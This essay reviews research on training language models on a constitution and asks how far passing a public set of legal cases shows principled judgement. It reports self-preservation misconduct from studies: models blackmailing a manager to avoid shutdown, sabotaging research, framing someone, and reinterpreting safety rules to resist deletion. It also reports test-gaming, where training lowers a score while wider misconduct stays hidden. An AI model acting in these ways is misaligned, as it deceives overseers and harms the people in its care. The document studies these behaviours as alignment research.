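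### Two ways to teach a constitution

A constitution, or model specification, is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe two approaches to writing one in *Model Spec Midtraining*. OpenAI's Model Spec leans towards clear rules, while Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leans towards values and judgement, in the hope that a model can work out what to do where no rule applies if it knows why the rules exist.

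Developers usually teach such a text through demonstrations, example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the text requires. These resemble decided cases, since the model is trained on results and has to infer what they have in common. Developers can also train the model on documents that discuss what the text requires and why, such as invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and research papers. These documents are more like textbooks, and the model learns from them as it does in pretraining, often before it has learned to act as an assistant. Researchers call this stage midtraining when it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

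### Training on cases that resemble the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that a manager called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. They averaged misconduct over three scenarios, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model in these experiments, had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have memorized them.

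The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 invented scenarios much like those in the test. The assistant in these examples always resisted the temptation, yet training on them reduced misconduct in the test only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then had a model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to be open, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still resisted every time but said much more about its ethical reasons.

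| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios, temptation resisted | about 30 million | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3 |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, but the extra instructions did more than add reasoning. They also named values the test rewards, such as honesty and deference to people. And the plainer responses also gave some reasons. In one published example, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". An experiment to isolate the effect of reasons would keep the values the same and vary only whether the response explains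 them.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table is better evidence that the model learned a principle. In this training set, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security specialist for a power grid wants to let automatic defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can respond. The assistant suggests ways to speed up approval but declines to name a new limit for automatic action, since that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

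Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. A model that had only learned to recognize bait in a company's email should gain little from the advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated assessment that looks for many other kinds of misconduct.

To produce the advice, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action in its own interest, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. The conversations therefore taught the principles that the test required, although in a different setting. A checker would still want to see this transfer, because fidelity includes applying a known principle to an unfamiliar situation. But it doesn't show that the model would find the right principle if nobody had selected it beforehand.

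The quality of the answers also mattered a lot. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant section of the constitution as a reference. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the starting point.

### When a good score hides a wider failure

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Judged by the blackmail test alone, Sonnet 4.5 would have seemed about as good as Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the company's tests.

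These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training scenarios were responsible. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in better-controlled experiments on Sonnet 4, where direct training on similar scenarios lowered the test score without reducing misconduct on the wider assessment. They consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect while leaving most of it in place.

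This is another example of shallow generalization, this time in a model's conduct, and it matters to anyone who checks a model against a canon. A *keystone set* is a set of questions that a person could answer correctly throughout only by understanding the concept. Even a set like that might stop showing whether a model understands the concept once a developer has trained the model on similar questions.

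Anthropic's researchers also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when they gave the AI in the sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, a result that resembles the altered cases described earlier. The reasons against sabotaging medical research don't depend on what the AI is called, so a model applying those reasons should have behaved the same under any name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name the model drifts away from the character that safety training gave it and acts more like the AIs in science fiction.

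All of these results come from a company's account of its own models. Claude wrote most of the training material, and automated graders scored the wider assessment. If a grader shares Claude's writing habits, it may reward a familiar way of talking about ethics. The main test has only three scenarios, and a model might behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

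### Reciting the constitution and applying it

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted, revised and graded the texts. Some of the documents criticize the constitution, as real commentary would. Training on a large collection of these documents, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not mention the blackmail scenario.

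A model could learn to recite the constitution from such documents without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues measured how well each of their experimental models remembered facts about the constitution, how well it answered open-ended questions about its values, and how often it resorted to blackmail. Models that remembered more also answered the open-ended questions better and resorted to blackmail less often. The researchers infer that the models had to some extent internalized the text.

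This inference is weaker than it seems, because the models had trained on different amounts of material. Training on more documents could improve memory and conduct separately, without one causing the other. A stronger test would compare one model's conduct under the clauses it remembers well with its conduct under those it remembers badly.

Two other findings from Anthropic suggest that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. Reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to the open-ended questions. The models also answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think", and this difference remained in Opus 4.5. Similarly, a law student can describe a doctrine accurately in an exam and ignore it when advising a client.

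Google DeepMind's interpretability team used documents and demonstrations to teach Gemini 3 Flash a list of desirable traits. Early versions trained on the documents could name the traits more reliably but did not reliably show them in conversation. After the team improved its methods, demonstrations helped on all four of its tests of unfamiliar situations, and documents helped on most. Demonstrations could also teach the wrong lesson. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example looked sensible on its own, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

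It is also uncertain how much of Anthropic's improvement came from the content of the constitution. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but many of these stories were simply about AIs handling difficult conversations well. They may have changed the model's predictions of how an AI character behaves without teaching it any clause of the constitution.

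OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well with one trained on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The two models clearly differed on questions similar to the documents. On more realistic conversations, both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set, and on tests where the model acts as an agent, all three were about equal. Merely raising the subject of AI misconduct may therefore explain part of the effect. But these documents did not teach a constitution, and OpenAI left out the safety training that would normally follow, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

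### The same examples, different principles

Several principles can fit the same set of decided cases. *Gideon*, for example, fits both the actual rule and the cruder one that poor defendants without lawyers always win. Li and colleagues studied this problem using cheese as an example.

Researchers wrote demonstrations in which an assistant expresses preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, that could come from valuing affordability or from valuing American things. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on the same demonstrations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

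According to The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a document had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. This suggests that commentary on a canon can influence which principle a model draws from it.

The effect is less dependable than the original experiment suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated it on six models with funding from the UK AI Security Institute and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. They point out that documents praising American values may make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever sees the cheese examples. To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples, one needs a positive value for

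interaction = *T*(documents and examples) − *T*(examples only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

where *T* is how strongly the model shows the value in question. If documents and examples each have a separate effect and these simply add up, the result is zero.

Testing six models on two values gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's interaction was 0.160 for American values but −0.040 for affordability, while Mistral Nemo's were 0.010 and 0.199, respectively. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

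### From conversations to conduct

Li and colleagues also applied their method to scenarios like the one with Kyle's affair. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the specification, then on short conversations demonstrating it. The test scenarios were very different from these conversations. In them, the models acted as email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to prevent it by doing harm.

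The rival method in the study used only demonstrations, with the assistant's reasoning included. It follows one stage of OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* method. The table gives the misconduct rates that Li and colleagues reported and those that Baines and colleagues measured when they retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, retested (%) | Qwen3-32B, reported (%) | Qwen3-32B, retested (%) |
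|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68 | 67.4 | 54 | 50.9 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48 | 47.9 | 14 | 14.0 |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5 | 3.3 | 7 | 10.7 |

The agreement is close, and Baines and colleagues got similar rates when they repeated the demonstration stage. Their check is only partly independent because they reused the original test, demonstrations and document-trained component. It confirms the measurements but cannot show whether a different test of the same principle would give the same result.

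The specification also directly addressed the temptation in the test. The models applied a lesson from conversation to action, which is an achievement, but they didn't have to work out how a general text applies to a problem its writers had not considered.

The advantage of the documents shrank as Li and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with reasoning eventually did as well as the combined method, and both approached zero misconduct. The main benefit of the documents may therefore be that the model needs fewer demonstrations to reach the same behaviour. The two models might also still differ on a harder test, since this one can't separate models that both score near zero.

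### Rules with and without reasons

A model can know a rule and still misread it. Li and colleagues use the term *policy misuse* for cases where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The Decoder describes models that counted their own deletion among the irreversible actions a rule was meant to prevent, and used the rule to justify resisting. This is a failure of interpretation in the legal sense, because the model follows the words of the rule but defeats its purpose.

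To find out what prevents policy misuse, the researchers wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules and was about as long as the second. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations helped most, but detailed subrules also reduced misuse without stating reasons.

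*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found much less benefit from giving reasons for rules. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said only that the constitution assigned the rules, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to the United States. The models adopted the preferences in their constitutions, and two of them could give the matching justification when asked. But none did better than the original model on a misconduct test similar to Anthropic's, and two did slightly worse. When the researchers later rewarded the models for breaking a rule, all three learned to argue that the rule did not apply.

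Patriotism is a strange reason to refuse to help people cause harm, so this is a weak test of how well good reasons work. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every explanation will make a model interpret its rules faithfully.

### Clauses without examples

None of these experiments separates the clauses a model saw applied from those it only read about. Baines and colleagues did separate them, using an invented charter for AI clerks who assign crews to trading voyages. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has any specialty the voyage requires, and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry number.

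The training documents covered all seven clauses. The demonstrations depended on only five, leaving out the weekly limit and the deferrals. After the demonstrations, models followed those five almost perfectly, even without training on the documents. On cases that depended on the other two, the documents raised the rate of correct answers from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% for the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The documents contained worked examples of these clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions.

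So the models learned something from reading about a clause, but far less than from seeing it applied. The experiment is weaker evidence about principles, because a clerk could not work out from any principle that the weekly limit is three voyages. A model has to remember that number, just as it has to remember the line drawn in *Scott*. But governing texts contain many such lines, and a developer who demonstrates only some of them should not expect the model to observe the rest.

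Training on demonstrations of some clauses can even make a model less likely to follow the others. In a second experiment, the models read about an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules, and then trained on programs that used four of them. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those four, on problems designed to call for them, rose from 75.8% to 91.2%, but its use of the other four fell from 74.6% to 49.6%. A model trained on a canon that covers only part of a text might similarly get better at applying the clauses the canon covers and worse at applying the rest.

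### Contrary examples

A few examples that contradict the text can also change a model's behaviour without changing what it says about the text. Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew that the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In later cases where the favoured crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, so that the clerk chose a cheaper crew than the one the charter favoured, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

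The model had a good reason to change, even though the result looks like extreme fragility. The rule "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 demonstrations, whereas the charter did not fit the 164 that had been changed. The two rules gave the same answer in all the others. In a further experiment, the researchers included equal numbers of demonstrations favouring each rule, and this also removed most of the documents' effect.

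Li and colleagues' method was somewhat more robust in the self-preservation scenarios. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the demonstrations there, misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. With 20% reversed, it rose to 67%, about its starting rate.

The two charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air gave much the same answers in conversation. Both knew the clauses and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while it reasoned, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The problem appeared only when the model had to choose between the crew the charter favoured and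 a cheaper one, so questions about the charter would not have revealed it.

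## How much does passing a public canon prove?

Suppose a model gives the accepted answer in every case of a public canon. A checker wants to conclude that it will also be right about cases nobody has decided yet. How strongly the score supports that conclusion depends on how often a system without fidelity would get the same score.

### The argument

The argument starts from a rule about evidence called the law of likelihood. According to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), which credits the rule to Ian Hacking, data support one hypothesis over another whenever they are more probable under the first. A right answer in an exam is evidence that a student knows the subject rather than guessing, because students who know the subject are right more often, but it is no evidence that the student isn't cheating, because cheats are right just as often.

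For a canon, the two hypotheses are that the model is a *principled system* or a *memorizing system*. A principled system applies the governing rule to the facts in both old and new cases. A memorizing system repeats the answers to cases it has read and relies on surface associations for the rest. Real models probably do some of both, but the two extremes make the calculation easier to follow.

The argument also depends on the factual premise that a memorizing system passes famous cases about as often as a principled one. The riddle experiment supports this premise, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on the original riddles and differed widely only on the altered ones.

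If both premises are true, a pass on a famous case barely helps distinguish a system that memorized the answer from one that generalizes from principles. The factual premise is easier to challenge, because it will be false for some cases. A memorizing system may well fail on an unremarkable appeal that appeared once in its training data, so a pass on such a case is better evidence of principled generalization than a pass on *Gideon*.

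### Twenty famous cases or ten new ones

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. The pass rates in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If the cases are independent and the system passes all *n* of them, then

odds after the test = odds before the test × (principled pass rate / memorizing pass rate)ⁿ

where the odds compare the chance that the system is principled with the chance that it is memorizing.

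Suppose a principled system passes 95% of famous cases and a memorizing system passes 93%. Each pass multiplies the odds that the tested system is principled by 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02, and twenty passes multiply them by about 1.5. A checker who thought the two kinds equally likely before the test should now put the chance that the system is principled at about 60%.

Now assume the checker uses ten newly written cases, of which a principled system passes 90% and a memorizing system 60%. If the system passes all ten, the odds that it is principled are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A checker who began with even odds should now be about 98% confident that the system is principled. Passing around 190 famous cases would have the same effect.

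The result for new cases depends heavily on the assumption that a memorizing system would pass 60% of them. If most of the new cases closely resembled published ones, it might pass 80%, and ten passes would multiply the odds by only about 3.

Passing famous cases can even be evidence of memorization. Suppose a principled system passes 90% of them and a memorizing system passes 95%. Twenty passes would then multiply the odds of memorization by about 3. This could happen with a canon full of close decisions such as *Scott*, because a system that works out its own answers will sometimes side with the dissent.

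Hacking himself later noticed that the same likelihood ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in every application. Comparing 1.5 with 58 is probably safe, since both figures concern the same two hypotheses about the same system. But a checker shouldn't assume that 58 would mean the same strength of evidence for another text or kind of test.

### Cases that stand or fall together

Multiplying the pass rates assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that for a given kind of system, passing one case doesn't make passing the next more likely. Legal cases about the same clause probably don't meet this condition, because one habit can produce the right answer in many of them.

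Suppose half of all memorizing systems have learned that poor defendants without lawyers win, and nearly all of the ten new cases end that way. These systems pass each case 90% of the time. The other half have learned nothing useful and pass 30% of the time. The average pass rate is still 60%, but the chance that a memorizing system passes all ten rises from 0.6% to about 17%. Ten passes then multiply the odds that a system is principled by 2 instead of 58. Adding more cases of the same kind would never raise this above 2, because half of the memorizing systems pass them as easily as a principled system does.

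Passes on a public canon may have an even stronger common cause, since a model trained on the whole canon is likely to pass all the cases for that one reason. In the extreme, where a model passes either every case or none, twenty passes are no stronger evidence than one and multiply the odds by only 1.02.

### A system that is wrong throughout

The canon is much better at detecting an *erring system*, one that has misunderstood the whole text and would get each case right only half the time, by luck. The table gives the chance of a perfect score for all three systems, again using illustrative rates and assuming the cases are independent.

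| System | Pass rate, famous cases | Chance of passing all 20 | Pass rate, new cases | Chance of passing all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principled | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Memorizing | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Erring | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

A perfect score on the canon raises the odds that a system is principled rather than erring by a factor of more than 300,000. It raises the odds that the system is memorizing rather than erring by almost as much. A pass can therefore rule out gross error, but it does little to show whether the system is applying principles or repeating memorized answers.

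A bad score is also very informative. If a system gets only ten of the twenty famous cases right, the odds that it is an erring system rather than a memorizing one rise by a factor of about 700,000, and the odds that it is an erring system rather than a principled one rise by a factor of about 16 million. Dependence between the cases would shrink these figures, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

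One failure is much weaker evidence about which kind of system produced it. If a system that memorized the answers fails 7% of the time and one that understands the principles fails 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds of memorization by only 1.4. A failure is still useful because it is already an error on a settled point of law, whereas a pass on *Gideon* bears on undecided cases only through an inference about how the model reached its answer. Either memory or understanding should have been enough to get the case right, so the checker has good reason to investigate, though the cause may turn out to be a badly worded question.

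These comparisons cover only the hypotheses that somebody thought of. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, warns against treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis just because they fit it much better than one rival, when other rivals remain. In her example, seeing a white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it gives unlimited support, relative to that claim, to the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white. But it hardly tests that hypothesis against the possibility that only 30% are. Similarly, a perfect score on the canon rules out the erring system but is almost no evidence against the memorizing one. Ten new cases may then count heavily against memorization but not against a system that always favours poor defendants.

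### Why a canon is worse than a leaked test

Scores on any test that reached the training data are unreliable. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains why the standard statistical results on how closely measured error matches true error don't apply when a model is tested on its training data. This problem is worse for a public canon than for most leaked tests.

Further training can erase much of what a model learned from a leaked test file. But because the cases in a canon are famous, the new training data keeps including restatements of a case like *Gideon* in different words.

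People also retell the cases in a public canon with their reasons, so a model may have memorized the explanations along with the answers. A leaked multiple-choice test usually includes only the questions and the correct letters, so a model that memorized it might have trouble explaining its choices.

A canon is also fixed. When a mathematics test leaked, Zhang and colleagues could commission new problems to match it, but nobody can commission a replacement for *Gideon*, which is in the canon because the Supreme Court decided it. An invented case would be a different sort of test, and lawyers would have to agree on its answer.

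Finally, the developer knows what is in the canon and can train a model on those cases or similar ones. In Anthropic's experiments, such training improved the test score far more than it improved conduct elsewhere. A developer that never trains on the canon can still use it to choose which version of a model to release. Suppose it makes ten versions and releases one that passes all twenty cases. At the rates used above, and treating the versions as independent, the chance that at least one passes is 93% if the system memorizes and 99% if it is principled. A perfect score by the released version therefore multiplies the odds that the system is principled by only 1.06.

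Mayo calls practices like this *biasing selection effects*, and her main complaint about likelihood ratios is that they can leave these effects out. The ratio depends on how probable the reported result was under each hypothesis, regardless of how many other results someone discarded. A checker who knows about the nine other versions can include them in the calculation, but developers have little reason to report them, and the score looks the same whether or not they exist.

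### Keystone sets

If known questions are such weak evidence, it is not obvious why exams work for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

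They state this formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives every string in *X* a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *g*, is correct. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is then a minimal set of strings from *X* for which

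if *f* belongs to *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *g*

Anyone who gets everything in *S* right must have the correct interpretation, but getting only part of *S* right would not guarantee this.

The guarantee covers only people. Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone set is a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, though it would be enough for *F*ₗ to lie within *F*ₕ. Otherwise, a model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still have an interpretation other than *g*. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

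A memorized canon is an extreme example. For any set of published cases, one interpretation lists their accepted answers and is wrong about everything else. If a model can have that interpretation, no set of published cases is a keystone for it, however carefully lawyers chose them. But the formal framework treats every misinterpretation alike, even though a model that gets all the published cases right and all the others wrong is hardly plausible. The likelihood calculation avoids this problem by taking into account how probable each misinterpretation is.

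Mancoridis and colleagues also measured how often this kind of thing happens. They had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers had it use the concept to classify examples, write a new example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

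The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled only the classification rate, so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which means the models got about 28% of those questions wrong. In one failure, GPT-4o clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

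Defining a concept may be too easy a test, so the researchers also tried requiring a model to classify several examples correctly to pass. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on other examples. In another experiment, each model wrote an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then later judged which it was. The models' inconsistency averaged 0.22 on a scale where 1 is as inconsistent as guessing, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. At least some of the failures therefore came from models applying a concept inconsistently, not from a stable misunderstanding of it.

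*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people, because students also memorize definitions they can't apply. It also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues give no way to prove that a particular set of questions is a keystone, and that they did not test people on the same tasks. The post criticizes the doubling as well, but then halves all three failure rates, although the rates for writing and editing should not be halved.

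The lack of a human comparison is the most serious of these problems. Some of the writing tasks came with unrelated conditions, such as avoiding adjectives or starting with a word that begins with "M", so a model could fail without misunderstanding the concept. The psychology examples came from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided the right answers by majority vote. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors in their published examples. That seems true of the failed rhyme, but it doesn't establish how often people would fail. According to the post, people would probably fail less often than the models did. Despite these problems, a model that can define a concept evidently can't be trusted to use it, at least among these models from 2024 and early 2025.

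### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Philosophers of science have argued for almost two centuries about a very similar problem. A theory *accommodates* evidence that people used to build it, and *predicts* evidence that they didn't use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why prediction seems to count for more. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads for the last toss, but most people would trust only the second person.

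Maher reasons that the successful predictor probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is less than one in 10²⁹. The person who recited the results has given no sign of having a method. A model that passes a canon it has read is in the same position as the reciter. Its passing doesn't show that it can judge an undecided case, just as reciting past tosses doesn't show that someone can predict the next one.

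Some philosophers have denied that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes called its virtue "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis more credible. This challenges the argument about canons less than it seems to, because a checker can rely on other evidence that a model is principled, but that evidence doesn't come from the canon.

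John Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that what matters is whether the evidence was needed to build the theory, not which came first. By this standard, a decision from 1890 can be a proper test of an AI system if it never entered the training data, but last month's decision is not one if the developer has already used it for fine-tuning.

Worrall's standard example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light produces after passing through two slits. Those bands then support the theory with that wavelength filled in only if there is independent support for the basic idea that light is a wave. Similarly, a model may learn from *Scott* that the right to an appointed lawyer depends on actual imprisonment. If it then answers correctly about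 *Scott*, the answer confirms that it has learned this limit, but supports the claim that it understands the right to counsel only if there is separate evidence that it does.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already in hand, is a poor method only when nothing guards against overfitting. A theory overfits when it also captures accidents of the data. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Penny has no advantage if others can examine both theories and compare how well they balance simplicity against fit. Her successful predictions matter when others don't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived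 at them.

People who check commercial models are nearly always in this last situation. They can't find a rule about the right to counsel by inspecting billions of parameters, and they seldom know what the developer did to prevent overfitting. If researchers learn to identify such rules directly in the parameters, it will matter much less whether the model had seen the cases.

Mayo's own proposal is to look at how *severely* a test has probed a claim. Passing supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably not have passed so well if it were false. At the illustrative rates given earlier, a memorizing system would pass 84% of the time on a canon of twenty cases with a pass mark of eighteen. On ten new cases with a pass mark of nine, it would pass only 5% of the time.

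A test can be severe even if the data were already used to form the claim being tested. Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average exam score from the students' results. The calculated average is bound to fit the results, but the test is as severe as possible because a false average would not have fitted. Training on a case therefore disqualifies it as a test only if the training makes a system without fidelity likely to pass, as memorization does.

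### An explanation that always fits

Someone might object that memorization is too convenient a hypothesis, because a sceptic can say that a model had memorized whatever cases it passes. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses a similar example by the statistician Richard Royall, in which someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled pack of cards. The hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds makes this draw 52 times as probable as the hypothesis that the pack is normal does. If any other card had been drawn, a similar hypothesis would have had the same advantage.

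Royall accepts this result. He says the draw is evidence for the trick pack, but not enough to overcome our well-founded belief that packs are usually ordinary. By the same reasoning, memorization is much more plausible than the trick pack, because we have good grounds for taking it seriously before any test. Models complete truncated problems word for word and match citations to holdings. A sceptic who claimed that a model had memorized an unpublished case would have no such grounds.

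### Judges know the canon too

Human judges have also read *Gideon*, and nobody thinks less of their judgement for it. If knowing the canon beforehand made a pass worthless as evidence, a judge's pass would seem to be worthless too.

The same score can be better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model, because a person without understanding is less likely to get it. Memorizing the results of hundreds of cases without picking up the reasons is slow, dull work for a person. Suppose a law student without understanding would pass only 70% of the famous cases, and one with understanding would pass 95%. Twenty passes would then multiply the odds in favour of understanding by about 450, compared with the 1.5 calculated for a model. These rates are again illustrative, but the keystone framework suggests the same asymmetry.

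The asymmetry between people and models has limits. As the LessWrong post points out, students do pass exams by memorizing, which is one reason law schools often test them on invented disputes. People trust an experienced judge mostly because of a record of decisions in new cases that colleagues and appeal courts have reviewed, and a model could in principle build up a similar record.

### Good reasons

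A model can usually explain its answers, and a good explanation seems to be further evidence of understanding. The law of likelihood applies to explanations too. If a model has passed a case and given good reasons, the odds also change by a factor of

P(good reasons | pass, principled system) / P(good reasons | pass, memorizing system)

For *Gideon* this is close to 1, because a memorizing system can reproduce Justice Black's reasons as easily as the result. Two studies also suggest caution about relying on stated reasons. In the keystone experiment, the models misused many concepts they had defined correctly, and in the Strasbourg study, better-rated reasons hardly made a correct prediction more likely.

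Reasons for an answer to an unpublished case are better evidence than reasons for an answer to a published one. A memorizing system has no text to copy them from, so it must either adapt reasons from another case or invent some. The better the reasons fit the particular facts, the less likely such a system could have produced them.

### Whether memorized cases can teach the principle

The most interesting objection is that memorizing enough cases may itself produce understanding. Law students learn doctrine largely by reading decisions, and limited storage pushes a model to learn the rule that connects its cases. The dispute over prediction offers some support for this. Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them now seems about as reliable as the person who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern.

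Lange's explanation is that the original tosses looked like an *arbitrary conjunction*, a list of claims in which the truth of one doesn't support the others, such as that the sun is made of helium, that 3 August 2017 was a Thursday and that 17 is a prime number. Once the tosses follow a pattern, each confirmed toss supports the next.

A legal canon falls somewhere between the two sequences. *Gideon* and the later decision about line-ups follow from a shared concern with fair trials, so learning one helps with the other. The line between a fine and a jail sentence looks more arbitrary.

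The objection is right that training on cases can lead to principled generalization, so the checker has reason to think, before any test, that a model trained on a great deal of law may well be principled. That raises the checker's starting confidence, but it doesn't make passing the canon stronger evidence. If the pass rates are still 0.95 and 0.93, passing twenty famous cases raises the checker's confidence from 80% to only about 86%. Passing ten new cases with rates of 0.90 and 0.60 would raise it from 80% to over 99%.

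### What a canon can certify

Passing can show that a model decides the listed cases as the courts did. This is worth knowing about a model that answers questions from the public, even if every answer comes from memory, because many people will ask about well-known decisions and need the accepted result.

A pass is also good evidence that the model hasn't completely misread the text, confused the two sides of a case or received garbled instructions. Passing a canon is therefore a sensible minimum requirement before anyone pays lawyers to write and review new cases.

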